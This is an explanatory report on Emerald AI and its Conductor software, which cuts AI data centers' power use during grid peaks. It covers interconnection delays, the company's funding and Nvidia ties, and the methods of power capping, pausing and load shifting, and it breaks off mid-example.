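# Emerald AI: the company, its power-management software and its tests with utilities

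## What is Emerald AI, and what problem does it address?

Emerald AI, a company in Washington, D.C., sells software that lowers the electricity use of AI data centers when the power grid is short of capacity. Its product, Emerald Conductor, responds to a request from a utility or grid operator by changing the computing jobs a data center runs, so that the building temporarily draws less power. The company was in the news in September 2026 for launching the AI Energy Management Alliance, a coalition for flexible data centers, with Google and the chipmaker Nvidia (Harder, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, 2026).

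Emerald AI's business is based on the delay in supplying power to new data centers. A developer can build a data center in two or three years, but the power lines and plants to serve it often take much longer. Much of that delay comes from the need to meet demand during the few hours of the year when electricity use is highest.

### Why grids have room most of the time

Electricity is expensive to store in bulk, so a grid must supply it at the moment customers use it. Utilities therefore size their plants, lines and substations for peak demand, the highest electricity use a grid must serve, which occurs during only a few hours each year. In Texas, those hours fall in summer, when air conditioners run hardest. Demand there reached a record of about 85.5 gigawatts on August 10, 2023, according to ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and ERCOT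 estimates that 75 megawatts supply 18,750 homes in peak hours.) In Britain, demand peaks on winter evenings. On a mild April night, both grids need far less power, so plants stand idle and lines carry a fraction of their capacity.

How much slack this leaves varies from place to place. *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) puts the average use of the American grid at 50 percent of its capacity. Varun Sivaram is Emerald AI's founder and chief executive, so he has an interest in the figure. It is also a national average, which is of little use for judging any one substation. Some of the slack is unavailable, because plants need maintenance in the quiet seasons and operators keep spare lines and generators ready in case others fail. Still, it is ordinary grid engineering that the grid is under the most strain for only a few hours, and nobody in the debate disputes this.

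### Firm load

A large customer who asks for a connection normally gets firm service. *Speed to Power*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), defines this as service for which the utility works out how much generation, transmission and distribution capacity it needs to meet the customer's expected demand in every hour, builds whatever is missing, and charges the cost either to the new customer or to all its customers. The grid must therefore be able to supply such a customer, called a firm load, in full at any hour, even when the grid is most strained.

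*From Grid to Chip*, a 2026 review by Song, Kong and colleagues from Aalborg University in Denmark, describes how this assumption affects the calculation. The operator takes the thermal limit of its lines and substations (the power they can carry without overheating) and subtracts the capacity it has already allocated. It then compares the remainder with the newcomer's maximum draw at the annual peak. Suppose a substation can carry 1,000 megawatts, and its existing customers use 900 at the peak but 500 in a typical hour. A new 200-megawatt data center would exceed the limit by 100 megawatts at the peak, but would leave 300 megawatts spare in a typical hour. The standard calculation doesn't account for an offer by the data center to use only 100 megawatts in the few hours when the substation is full. Song and colleagues note that operators turn away some projects for this reason.

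Planning methods vary, but they tend to assume that large loads will draw their maximum power. Duke University's Nicholas Institute writes that American utilities typically model a large load at its own highest draw, whenever that occurs, under worst-case conditions. British planners have a statutory duty to assume that large industrial loads will draw their peak even in extreme situations, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a report on a London trial by Emerald AI, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the British network owner National Grid and the cloud-computing firm Nebius.

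The caution is reasonable, because a planner who counts on a customer to limit its demand may have to black out a neighborhood if the customer doesn't. The rule also did little harm while demand grew slowly and in small pieces. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026), Nvidia's statement on the coalition, argues that utilities designed their procedures for buildings with flat, static demand, which seems historically accurate. Those procedures are poorly suited to a single campus that wants several hundred megawatts and could vary its draw within minutes.

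### The wait for a connection

Interconnection is the process of studying, approving and building a large customer's link to the grid. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), written for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit of power engineers, describes how this works at American utilities that have a formal process for large loads. The process has seven phases: preliminary talks, an application, a first screening, a study of the effects on the wider system, a study of the equipment the site needs, a signed agreement, and construction.

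Construction is often the slow part. Kahrl and Frick cite American Transmission Company, a Midwestern utility, which expects its planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months. Extending a line will take at least another 18 months, and possibly 60. Thomas and Matevosyan show a timeline of about ten years for major new transmission, including seven for planning and permits.

The total wait for a grid connection varies widely by place. Song and colleagues list lead times, from planning to a working connection, of ten years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, seven in London, Frankfurt and Virginia, five in Atlanta and two and a half in Dallas. Virginia's wait matters most for the industry because the state has 11.3 gigawatts of data centers in operation and another 37.5 planned. *Multiscale grid intelligence to fight artificial intelligence data center grid defection*, published in January 2026, says that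 a connection in the United States or Europe can take more than five years. Sivaram writes that a new American data center "can wait a decade or more". That may be true of particular projects, but it is longer than the lead time Song and colleagues give for any of the three American regions, so it is better read as the long end of the range than as the usual case.

Queues for grid connections have meanwhile grown out of proportion to the grids themselves. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, reported in *Our response to the recent surge in demand connection applications* (2025) that contracted offers for new demand had tripled from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. Almost all the growth was on the high-voltage transmission system, where offers rose from 17 to 97 gigawatts. By comparison, British demand peaked at 45 gigawatts on February 11, 2026, according to *The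 New Race for Power*, a commentary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In July 2026, Ofgem attributed between 73 and 80 gigawatts of the queue to data centers.

In Texas, large customers waiting to connect to the grid had requested 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By mid-2026, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, counted more than 438 gigawatts of requests, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. Nearly 90 percent of the requests came from data centers.

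Most of this requested capacity will probably never be built. Thomas and Matevosyan explain that developers sometimes file several applications for one facility because they can't tell how long a connection will take or what it will cost. They also cite a February 2026 count by the research firm Cleanview, which found about 650 planned data center projects in the United States with a combined peak of 176 gigawatts. That is less than half of what data centers had requested in Texas alone a month later. In Britain, a place in the queue used to cost little, and Greenberg Traurig compares it to a free option on the future value of having electricity. Ofgem has proposed a refundable fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt to deter speculators.

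The wait has several causes, and a company like Emerald AI can address only some of them. Software that reduces a data center's power draw at peak demand may remove or postpone the need for a new line. It can't clear phantom projects from further up the queue or speed up delivery of a transformer that the site needs anyway. Song and colleagues cite International Energy Agency estimates that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

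Some developers are building their own power plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) describes the same trend in gas connections, with around 117 active inquiries and applications that the regulator understands to come mainly from data centers that want to start operating before their electricity connection is ready.

### Demand response and flexible connections

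Demand response, in which customers lower or shift their electricity use on request when the grid is strained, usually for payment, is much older than AI. Sivaram says Google runs about a gigawatt of demand response across the United States. Curtailment, by contrast, is a required cut in a customer's power draw for a set time. In heavy industry, it often means stopping a production line or disconnecting a site. A data center can instead make a partial cut, and the Nicholas Institute also counts moving the load to a facility elsewhere as curtailment.

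Ordinary demand response does little for a data center that is still waiting for a grid connection. A customer with a firm connection can earn money by cutting its power use on hot afternoons, but the utility has already built the full capacity to serve it. With a flexible, or non-firm, connection, the utility connects the customer on condition that it cuts its power use when told to. Because the utility can rely on those cuts, it may skip some upgrades or finish them later, which gives the customer an earlier connection date. In Britain, the network may curtail a non-firm customer by up to 100 percent during faults, outages or heavy loading, typically without payment.

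In the United States, power plants have historically had this choice, but their customers have not. Kahrl and Frick discuss two versions that regulators could adapt. Under provisional service, the customer accepts curtailment only until the utility has built the missing capacity. Under "as available" service, the arrangement could last indefinitely. The difference matters to whoever finances the building. Developers told Ofgem that non-firm connections should stay voluntary and come with a clear path to firm service, and that extra obligations make projects harder to fund. Ofgem has nonetheless been considering mandatory curtailment as a backstop for emergencies.

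American rules began to change on June 18, 2026, when the Texas utility commission approved a scheme that lets large customers use part of the grid before the full transmission buildout, provided they let ERCOT reduce their consumption when local lines are full. The same day, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction (Texas is outside it) to justify or change their rules for large customers. It told them to address five subjects, including new transmission services for flexible loads.

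### Which computing jobs can wait

All this assumes that an AI data center can reduce its power use. Its electricity goes mostly to running and cooling graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the calculations for AI models. How much harm a slowdown does depends on what the chips are working on.

Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, often for weeks. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. In batch inference, a customer submits a large job, such as a million documents to classify, and collects the results later. In live inference, a person or another program is waiting for the reply.

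*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Emerald AI and its partners, distinguishes work that depends on throughput, the amount of work a cluster completes in a day, from work that is sensitive to latency, the delay before a single answer. Training, fine-tuning and batch inference depend on throughput. If such a job runs at reduced speed from five to seven in the evening, it finishes somewhat later, but the result is just as good. A chatbot, however, becomes worse if every reply takes an extra ten seconds.

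Training jobs can also stop entirely and resume later from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's parameters and whatever else the run needs to continue. Engineers already save checkpoints at regular intervals in case hardware fails. A resumed job has to repeat any work done since its last checkpoint. If the grid operator gives some notice, the job can stop right after a checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

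Live inference can't be delayed, but an operator with data centers in several regions can sometimes send requests to one where the grid is under less strain, as long as the answer still arrives quickly enough.

How flexible a data center can be therefore depends on its business, and AI data centers vary widely. Ofgem reports industry advice that a center for AI training may be better suited to flexible operation than one that provides cloud services. A center devoted to live chatbots has little work it can slow down on site. Slowing down has a drawback even for a training center, because its owner has bought very expensive chips and wants to keep them busy.

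### The bargain

Emerald AI proposes that data centers should be connected sooner if they cut their power draw when the grid is most strained. The 200-megawatt data center in the example above could connect today, with no new equipment at the substation, if its operator promised to drop to 100 megawatts whenever the substation is full. If this happened for 50 hours a year, the data center would give up about 0.3 percent of the electricity it could have used, and it might open several years earlier. Few developers would refuse, and the Nicholas Institute calls faster access to power the strongest incentive for them to take part. Applying the same reasoning nationally, Sivaram sees room for 100 gigawatts of flexible data centers on the existing grid.

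The deal is riskier for the utility. If it connects the data center without reinforcing the substation, and the data center fails to cut its power use one August afternoon, the utility has nothing to fall back on. The trial partners in London write that flexibility has to be "repeatable, enforceable, and verifiable" for planners to treat it as a substitute for equipment. The Nicholas Institute suggests that state regulators require utilities to include binding commitments of this kind in their studies and give priority to the customers who make them. Before a utility will agree to that, somebody has to demonstrate that a cluster of chips can hit a power target on command while it is working.

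## Who founded Emerald AI, who funds it, and what are its ties to Nvidia?

Emerald AI has run such demonstrations with utilities, cloud companies and Nvidia since May 2025. Some of these partners own shares in the company, and others employ people who invest in or advise it. Knowing who these backers are and what they stand to gain makes the results easier to judge.

### Varun Sivaram

Before founding Emerald AI, Varun Sivaram spent most of his career working on ways to produce more energy. He grew up in Silicon Valley, where his father, a materials scientist from India, became president of the storage company Western Digital. According to *Can AI help save the grid?*, an interview on the podcast With Great Power, Sivaram studied engineering and international relations at Stanford, then physics at Oxford, where a fellow student accidentally discovered that a mineral called perovskite made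 a remarkably efficient solar cell. This was in 2012, a year after the American solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt. Solar startups were struggling, and Sivaram went into policy instead.

He led the energy and climate program at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and in 2018 published *Taming the Sun*, a book on the future of solar power. He then spent two years in India as chief technology officer of ReNew Power, a large clean-energy producer. In 2021 he joined the Biden administration as an adviser to John Kerry, the president's climate envoy, and ran clean-energy diplomacy for him. His last job before Emerald AI was head of strategy and innovation at Ørsted, the Danish offshore wind company.

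The idea behind Emerald AI goes back to Sivaram's 2018 book. According to Blum's *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass* (2026), the book described Microsoft's work on moving computing between sites to follow clean energy. In another interview, MCJ's *Turning AI Data Centers Into Grid Allies with Emerald AI* (2026), Sivaram recalled writing half a chapter about data centers that would send their work to wherever solar power was abundant. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on its first field test, cites the book for its central hypothesis that AI jobs have enough slack for demand response. The company needed to test this hypothesis because a 2018 book is weak evidence about today's AI clusters.

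The book proposed moving computing around to use more solar power, but the purpose had changed by then. While working for a renewable developer, Sivaram saw that AI's demand for electricity was growing faster than anyone could build power plants, and that waits for grid connections were getting longer. "I realized we couldn't build our way out of this," he told Blum, so he turned from supplying energy to managing demand for it.

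He also chose software deliberately. Axios' *Cleantech veteran hopes to "turn AI energy crisis on its head"* (2025) reports that he believes almost all cleantech companies that made money for investors sold software. In 2017 he co-published a report arguing that venture capital is a poor fit for capital-heavy energy startups because they take so long to make a profit. In Cleaning Up's *Can We Stop Data Centres Breaking The Grid?* (2026), he admitted to host Michael Liebreich that he was once wrong about how long perovskite cells would take to reach the market. With Emerald AI he wanted to get from prototype to commercial use in two years instead of two decades.

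A software company can test its product within months because others have already bought the chips and built the data center, but it then depends on those owners for every test. Many of Emerald AI's ties to other companies result from this dependence.

### The founding date

Most accounts say Emerald AI was founded in late 2024, and Axios gives the month as November. That matches two statements from March 2026: Sivaram told Cleaning Up that the company was incorporated 16 months earlier, and Blum said it was founded 16 months earlier. Sivaram was less exact in his MCJ interview of February 2, 2026, where "about a year and a month ago" would mean around the start of 2025.

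The exception is *Emerald AI raises $22.7M, new SEC filing reports* (Janney, 2026), a Virginia business magazine article that dates the founding to 2020. It also dates the company's incorporation to "last year", which would be 2025. The 2020 date doesn't fit Sivaram's career either, since he joined Kerry's staff in 2021 and then went to Ørsted. November 2024 is almost certainly right.

### The other leaders

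Ayse Coskun, the chief scientist, is a professor at Boston University who worked on this problem before the company existed. In 2021 and 2022, she and three colleagues, including Daniel Wilson, who is now also at Emerald AI, published methods for computing centers to take part in demand response while still giving users the service they were promised. That work was on high-performance computing for science and engineering, and according to the Phoenix paper, earlier studies mostly used ordinary processors or simulations. Dina (2026), in *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*, writes that Coskun's research "opened the field". This is generous, since Sivaram himself credits Google and Microsoft Research with much of the groundwork.

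The remaining leaders previously worked in cloud computing and solar power, according to Emerald AI's June 2026 presentation to the Energy Systems Integration Group. Shayan Sengupta, who runs engineering, led a storage group at Amazon's cloud business. Mansi Shah, the head of product, was a chief technologist at the software company VMware. Aroon Vijaykar, the chief commercial officer, headed corporate development at Sunrun, a home solar company.

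Nasdaq Private Market's *Emerald AI Stock*, a page for traders in private shares, lists three board members besides Sivaram, none of them from Nvidia: David Katz, Rob Toews and Markus Specks. Katz and Toews work for Radical Ventures, the venture capital firm that led the first funding round. Sivaram says he considers the firm a co-founder.

### Four rounds of funding

Emerald AI has announced four rounds:

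| Announced | Round | Amount | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Seed | $24.5 million | Radical Ventures | Not public |
| October 2025 | Seed extension | $18 million | Radical Ventures and Lowercarbon Capital | Not public |
| March 31, 2026 | Strategic round | $25 million | Energy Impact Partners | About $250 million, including the new money (reported) |
| August 25, 2026 | Series A | $150 million | Energize Capital and DCVC | $1.05 billion |

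The March valuation is the least certain entry. Axios' *Scoop* attributes it to two unnamed sources, and Emerald AI and Energy Impact Partners declined to comment. Axios names two firms as leaders of the October round, while The American Bazaar names only Lowercarbon.

The four amounts add up to $217.5 million. SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026) puts the total at more than $220 million. The difference of at least $2.5 million may come from investments outside the announced rounds, such as a stake that National Grid's venture arm took in 2025. National Grid didn't disclose the amount.

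According to Janney, the company reported to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on February 20, 2026 that it had raised about $22.7 million from 20 investors. This was probably the March round before it closed, since Axios had reported that the company was raising $25 million. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Emerald AI Raise?* seems to count this money twice. It gives a total of $124.4 million without the Series A, including the $42.5 million of seed money, the $25 million round, and "private equity" entries of $34.2 million for 2025 and $22.8 million for 2026. The 2026 entry is almost exactly the amount in the SEC filing, and the 2025 entry may well come from an earlier filing for the seed money. Without these two entries, the total is $67.5 million, which agrees with the $68 million that Blum reported in March.

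If the March figure is right, the company's valuation roughly quadrupled in five months. If the $1.05 billion includes the $150 million of new money, investors valued the existing company at $900 million, or 3.6 times the March figure; if not, they valued it at 4.2 times that figure. During those months Emerald AI had begun commercial use at a data center in California, but its first full-size site had not yet opened, so the valuation mostly reflects investors' expectations for the company's future.

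### Who the investors are

The early money came from venture capital firms and well-known individuals. According to the launch announcement (Emerald AI, 2025), the individuals included Kerry, Sivaram's former boss; Malcolm Turnbull, the former Australian prime minister; Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford AI researcher; and John Doerr, chairman of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, became an adviser.

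Large companies invested later, and many of them sell equipment or electricity to data centers. Mercom India's *Emerald AI Raises $150 Million Series A Funding at $1.05 Billion Valuation* has the fullest list of Series A investors. It includes the equipment makers Siemens and GE Vernova, the German power company RWE, and the venture arms of Samsung, Salesforce, the Saudi oil company Aramco and the Japanese power producer JERA. It also includes In-Q-Tel, which invests for the CIA and other American intelligence agencies. Several investors are also business partners. Sivaram told the podcast Volts that Siemens, Eaton and GE Vernova work with Emerald AI to connect its software to batteries, backup power systems and other on-site equipment.

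DCVC, which co-led the Series A, says that twelve of Emerald AI's investors are Fortune Global 500 companies and that all twelve sit on a strategic advisory board chaired by Nvidia. The board started in March 2026 with seven companies, according to InforCapital. SiliconANGLE says the board helps Emerald AI integrate its product with the members' products.

### Nvidia's roles

Nvidia has invested in all four rounds, initially through its venture arm, NVentures. Press accounts don't give the size of its stake. Emerald AI also belongs to Inception, Nvidia's program for startups, but this is the weakest tie because the program has thousands of members.

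All five of Emerald AI's completed demonstrations ran on Nvidia chips. The company's presentation lists 256 GPUs in Phoenix, 80 in Chicago, 96 in London, 160 split between Illinois and Virginia, and 144 in Oregon, for a total of 736. In Phoenix, the company also used Nvidia's management software to limit the chips' power and measure how much they drew, which is normal practice with Nvidia hardware. The tests offer no direct evidence about data centers that use other chips, such as the ones Google designs for itself.

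Nvidia also helped report the results. One of the Phoenix paper's fifteen authors, Zack MacFarland, works at Nvidia. Ten others are from Emerald AI, including Sivaram and Vijaykar, and the remaining four are from EPRI and the Phoenix utility Salt River Project. Marc Spieler, who leads Nvidia's energy business, wrote the company's own account of the test, *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. The paper thanks him in its acknowledgments. His post states that Emerald AI is an NVentures portfolio company.

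Emerald AI's first full-size site, called Aurora, will be a research center that Nvidia is opening in Manassas, Virginia, with the data center developer Digital Realty. Emerald AI expects it to hold about 25,000 GPUs, some 34 times as many as all five demonstrations combined. Nvidia's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* describes another pilot at an Nvidia data center in Santa Clara, California, with the city's utility. Both are real uses of the software, but Nvidia has more reasons to adopt it than an ordinary customer does. An order from a data center company with no stake in Emerald AI would be better evidence of demand.

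Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI also founded the alliance that lobbies for faster grid connections for flexible data centers. Nvidia is therefore involved in the product's funding, testing and early use, as well as in related lobbying.

Nvidia's main motive for backing Emerald is probably to sell chips, which are of little use in a data center without a grid connection. Spieler equates 100 gigawatts of new data centers with more than $2 trillion of investment, or about $20 billion per gigawatt, much of which would go to chips. By that measure, connecting a single gigawatt is worth far more to Nvidia than any share of a $1 billion startup. Sivaram told MCJ that he wants Nvidia "to sell trillions of dollars more GPUs."

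This gives Nvidia a reason to talk up the software, but also to make sure it works. If a flexible data center failed to cut its power use on a hot afternoon, utilities might stop offering such connections, and Nvidia would lose the sales it had hoped for. Nvidia's customers would also be unhappy with software that spoiled their training runs.

### Other overlaps between backers and partners

National Grid has the clearest double role, as both an investor and a trial partner. It announced its venture arm's investment in Emerald AI in the same statement as the London trial. During the trial, it sent some of the requests to cut power that Emerald AI had to meet. Steve Smith, who runs the venture arm and is also the group's strategy chief, said on Cleaning Up that the fund gives startups a chance to prove their products on National Grid's networks, then profits from its shares if they succeed.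 He recalled that when Sivaram pitched the product to him, he thought it was what he would have invented as his "perfect product".

David Rousseau, president of Salt River Project, is listed as an adviser in Emerald AI's June 2026 presentation. His utility helped set the targets for the Phoenix test, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. It isn't clear whether he was already an adviser at the time. The July 2025 launch announcement lists Raimondo as an adviser but doesn't mention Rousseau, so he may have joined after seeing the results. Arizona Public Service, the other utility consulted on the targets, is not among the investors and advisers Emerald AI names.

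Two investors have links to the tools used in that test. One is Lukas Biewald, chief executive of Weights & Biases, who had backed the company by its launch. Emerald AI used his firm's software to collect data on the chips' power and the speed of the jobs. This overlap seems harmless, because the software is a widely used logging tool and Oracle, which owned the cluster, supplied its own power readings.

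Emerald AI's 2026 presentation lists Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, as a personal investor. The test ran its jobs through a Databricks platform, and according to Spieler, Frankle guided the choice of jobs and how much slowdown each could tolerate. Those tolerances largely determine whether a test counts as a success. For example, a 40 percent slowdown passes if the limit is 50 percent but fails if it is 25 percent. The launch announcement mentioned "other distinguished investors" without naming Frankle, so he may have invested before or after the test.

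Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Kate Brandt, its chief sustainability officer, both invested personally in Emerald AI. Sivaram told MCJ that he invited them because of Google's earlier work on flexible computing. Google itself isn't among the named investors, and it wasn't a partner in any of the five demonstrations. The executives' investments matter more for the alliance, where Google and Emerald AI argue for the same rules.

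Emerald AI also has a tie to the source of Sivaram's 100-gigawatt figure, a Duke University study published in February 2025. Axios' *Nvidia stakes new startup that flips script on data center power* reported that the study's lead author, Tyler Norris, was among the company's advisers by July 2025. His role doesn't make the estimate wrong, but he can't be cited as independent support for the company's use of it.

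Some of the media coverage comes from interested parties too. Shayle Kann, who interviewed Sivaram on his podcast for Latitude Media, is a partner at Energy Impact Partners and led its investment in Emerald AI, as he told listeners before the interview. National Grid sponsors Cleaning Up, as Liebreich mentioned on air.

### How the ties affect the evidence

None of this suggests that anyone made up results. Several parties can measure power draw, so it would be hard to fake in front of a utility and a cloud company. Oracle, EPRI and Nebius, which all took part in tests, are not among the named investors. The Phoenix results also went through peer review at *Nature Energy*. Reviewers can check a paper's methods and reasoning, though they don't normally repeat an experiment of this kind.

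The ties matter more for decisions made before and after a test, such as which jobs to run, how much they may slow down, how much to cut power and which results to publish. People who want the software to succeed can make these choices in good faith and still set an easier test than a skeptical grid operator would. A startup raising money also has little reason to publicize a failed test. Emerald AI published its Phoenix results in the same announcement as its seed round, and the London report came out in the month of the $25 million round.

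The tests are therefore good evidence that the software can do what the partners asked, but weaker evidence that it would meet demands set by someone with no stake in the result. Testing at Aurora could provide more independent evidence. According to DCVC, it will involve EPRI, the local utility, Dominion, and the regional grid operator, PJM. None of the three is a named investor, and Dominion and PJM would bear the risk if the site failed to reduce its power use when asked.

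## How does the software cut a data center's power use?

Emerald Conductor runs between the grid operator's systems and the computers in a data center. When a request to cut power arrives, it identifies which computing jobs can be slowed or paused, sends commands to the chips, and compares power readings with the target until the event ends. In a hypothetical example, a cluster draws 100 kilowatts (kW), a little less than the one in the London trial, and the utility asks it to use 25 kW less for three hours on a hot afternoon.

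### The request

Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius list five things that a request must specify:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time before the event begins | 30 minutes |
| Target | Power level to reach, in kilowatts or as a percentage cut | 75 kW |
| Duration | Time to stay at the target | 3 hours |
| Ramp down | Time allowed for reaching the target | 15 minutes |
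| Ramp up | Time allowed for returning to normal | 15 minutes |

If the utility sends this request at 4:30 p.m., the cluster starts reducing its power at 5:00 and reaches 75 kW by 5:15. It stays there until 8:15 and is back to normal by 8:30. Requests can also require an immediate cut, as some did in London. Sivaram told Cleaning Up that one of these arrived while his team was asleep.

The ramp up protects the grid after the event. Customers who have cut their electricity use often want to catch up, and if they all do so at once, they can cause a second peak, which engineers call snapback. A cluster could cause snapback by restarting every paused job in the same minute, so the utilities in Phoenix required the test cluster to stay below its earlier power level when the event ended.

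A percentage target also needs a baseline, because a cluster's power use changes as jobs start and finish. If the example cluster is drawing only 85 kW at 5:00, a ceiling of 75 kW requires a cut of 10 kW, but a 25 percent cut from the current level would bring the cluster down to about 64 kW. The Phoenix test used the cluster's average load as its baseline. For a substation close to its limit, a fixed ceiling is more useful, since the equipment overheats at a certain number of kilowatts regardless of what the customer was using before.

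Requests have reached Conductor in different ways. In Phoenix, the data company Amperon sent it forecasts of when grid demand would peak. In London, National Grid and EPRI typed their requests into an online portal that Emerald AI built. Williams and colleagues write that Conductor can also follow a signal that changes continuously, such as the current carbon emissions of the grid's electricity.

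### Which jobs may slow down

Conductor needs to know how much delay each job can tolerate. Colangelo and colleagues sorted the jobs in Phoenix into four flexibility tiers:

- Flex 0 allows no slowdown.
- Flex 1 allows up to 10 percent lower average throughput over three to six hours.
- Flex 2 allows up to 25 percent lower average throughput over the same period.
- Flex 3 allows up to 50 percent.

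The team measured throughput in training steps or tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per second. Because the limits apply to an average, a job can run far below them for part of the period. A Flex 3 job may stop completely for three hours of a six-hour period if it runs at full speed for the other three.

A job's tier reflects what the data center has promised the customer as well as the type of job. In three of the four job mixes in Phoenix, the team labeled inference on a small Llama model as Flex 0. In the other mix, it labeled inference on the same model as Flex 1, 2 and 3. The labels can reasonably differ because the same model can do live inference for one customer and batch inference for another.

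The four tiers are one way to express how much delay a job can tolerate, and other sites may do it differently. Spieler says customers can label their own jobs, or Emerald AI's software can predict how flexible the jobs are. In London, Conductor took the priorities from SLURM, a widely used program that decides which job runs next on a cluster, so nobody had to create new labels. Sivaram has also described a scale on which customers rate their jobs from 0 to 100.

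Customers need a reason to label jobs as flexible, because those who get nothing for accepting delays will sensibly mark every job as urgent. Sivaram acknowledged on Cleaning Up that cloud companies don't normally offer different service levels for this purpose. Colangelo and colleagues suggest rewarding flexible customers with lower prices or better access to chips. Steve Smith of National Grid expects customers to be more flexible than they now admit once they are offered a price. He recalled that Intel once insisted no price would make it stop its chip plants during a Californian power crisis, but that a high enough price eventually did.

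### Four ways to reduce power

**Power capping** limits how much power a chip may draw. To stay under the limit, the chip lowers its clock frequency and voltage, so it does fewer calculations per second. The power a chip uses for calculation is roughly proportional to the frequency times the square of the voltage. Lowering both therefore cuts power by a larger percentage than it cuts speed, at least at first.

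Colangelo and colleagues measured this on Nvidia A100 chips, which are rated at about 400 watts. Caps slightly below that level slowed the jobs modestly, but lower caps slowed them much more. Medium caps slowed training a model from scratch more than they slowed fine-tuning or inference. *GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026), a study from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, found something similar on older Nvidia chips rated at 300 watts. The two researchers have no part in Emerald AI's tests. These older chips did the most work per unit of energy when capped at 150 watts, so halving the power of a chip that normally runs near 300 watts should cut its speed by no more than about half.

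Capping is also the fastest control. Setting a new limit takes about 5 milliseconds, and in the EPFL experiments the chips' power had fallen close to its new target about 97 milliseconds after the grid signal arrived. The job keeps running throughout and doesn't need to save anything first.

**Pausing a job** cuts power much more because the job's chips stop calculating, but the job makes no progress until it resumes. A training job must also save a checkpoint before it stops and load it again afterward. Colangelo and colleagues treat this extra time as negligible because grid events are rare and training often runs for days or weeks. That is reasonable if the grid operator needs cuts on a few summer afternoons, but less so if it wants to send several requests a day.

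**Giving a job fewer chips** lets it make some progress during the event. A training run on 64 chips might continue on 32, leaving the other 32 idle. This takes longer than capping because the run has to save a checkpoint and restart. Of the combinations Colangelo and colleagues tested that left the chips' power limits alone, mixing this method with pausing gave the best average throughput. A data center whose owner doesn't want outside software changing those limits could still use this combination.

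**Geographic load shifting** sends work to a data center on a less strained grid. It is the main option for live inference. In the setup Williams and colleagues describe, data centers in Virginia and Illinois both had the same language model loaded. A load balancer sent each new request to one site or the other, depending on how quickly each was responding. To reduce power in Virginia, Emerald AI capped the chips there and took some of them out of service. Replies from Virginia became slightly slower, so the load balancer sent more traffic to Illinois.

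The delay for users was small. Those whose requests stayed in Virginia waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first piece of an answer. Shifting work requires idle chips at the other site, which are expensive to keep in reserve, and it raises that site's power use. It therefore helps when a power line near one data center is overloaded, but moving work within a region doesn't relieve a region-wide electricity shortage, such as one caused by a heat wave.

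### The Simulator

With dozens of jobs and several controls for each, there are too many combinations to try on a running cluster. Conductor uses a model called the Emerald Simulator to predict how each combination would affect the cluster's power use and the speed of its jobs. Conductor then picks one that should reach the power target while keeping every job within its tier's limits.

Sivaram told Cleaning Up that AI agents make these decisions and that no human could solve the problem in real time. The Phoenix paper describes a more conventional method: an algorithm searches for the required power cut within limits set by the jobs' tiers. Humans would be too slow to do this by hand, but they would also be too slow to do the work of much ordinary scheduling software.

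For the Phoenix test, the team ran each job beforehand to measure how its speed and power changed under different controls. The Simulator used these profiles to predict power use, and its predictions were typically off from the measured power by about 4.5 percent of the cluster's average. On a cluster averaging 100 kW, that would be 4.5 kW, or almost a fifth of a 25 kW cut. The software therefore has to aim somewhat below the power target or adjust as readings come in.

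Profiling every job in advance is practical in a test but not in a commercial cloud, where customers submit new jobs all day. The later version of the software, which Emerald AI used in London, learned how each type of job responded to capping and pausing as the jobs ran, and kept the results as a library of power signatures.

These signatures help because jobs that draw the same power can slow by very different amounts when capped. Suppose two jobs each use 10 kW. Capped at 8 kW, one loses 5 percent of its speed and the other 15 percent. If both have the same tier, Conductor should cap the first one harder. When a similar job arrives the next day, Conductor can use the same signature from the start. For a completely new kind of job, it has to start with a guess, which it improves once it has some readings.

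Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius describe this use of prediction as a move away from reactive control, in which the software corrects the power only after it misses its target. Prediction matters most when a request allows little time, because the software may not have a chance to find the right setting by trial and error.

Emerald AI may also offer the Simulator separately. Sivaram said a company like Google, which has its own software for shifting computing work, could use the Simulator to check in advance whether a data center would meet a grid request.

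### Greedy and Fair policies

The Simulator can find many ways to reach the same target, and some are harder on particular customers than others. Colangelo and colleagues tried two rules for sharing the slowdown. The Greedy policy slows the most flexible jobs first and affects as few jobs as possible. The Fair policy spreads the slowdown across all flexible jobs, in proportion to what each can tolerate.

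Suppose the example cluster uses 40 kW for Flex 0 jobs, 30 kW for Flex 2 and 30 kW for Flex 3. For simplicity, we ignore the ramps and assume that a job's speed falls in proportion to its power, that paused chips draw no power, and that the tier limits apply over six hours.

Under the Greedy policy, Conductor pauses 25 kW of Flex 3 jobs for three hours of the six-hour period. Those jobs lose 50 percent of their throughput, which is the most they are allowed to lose. All other jobs run at full speed.

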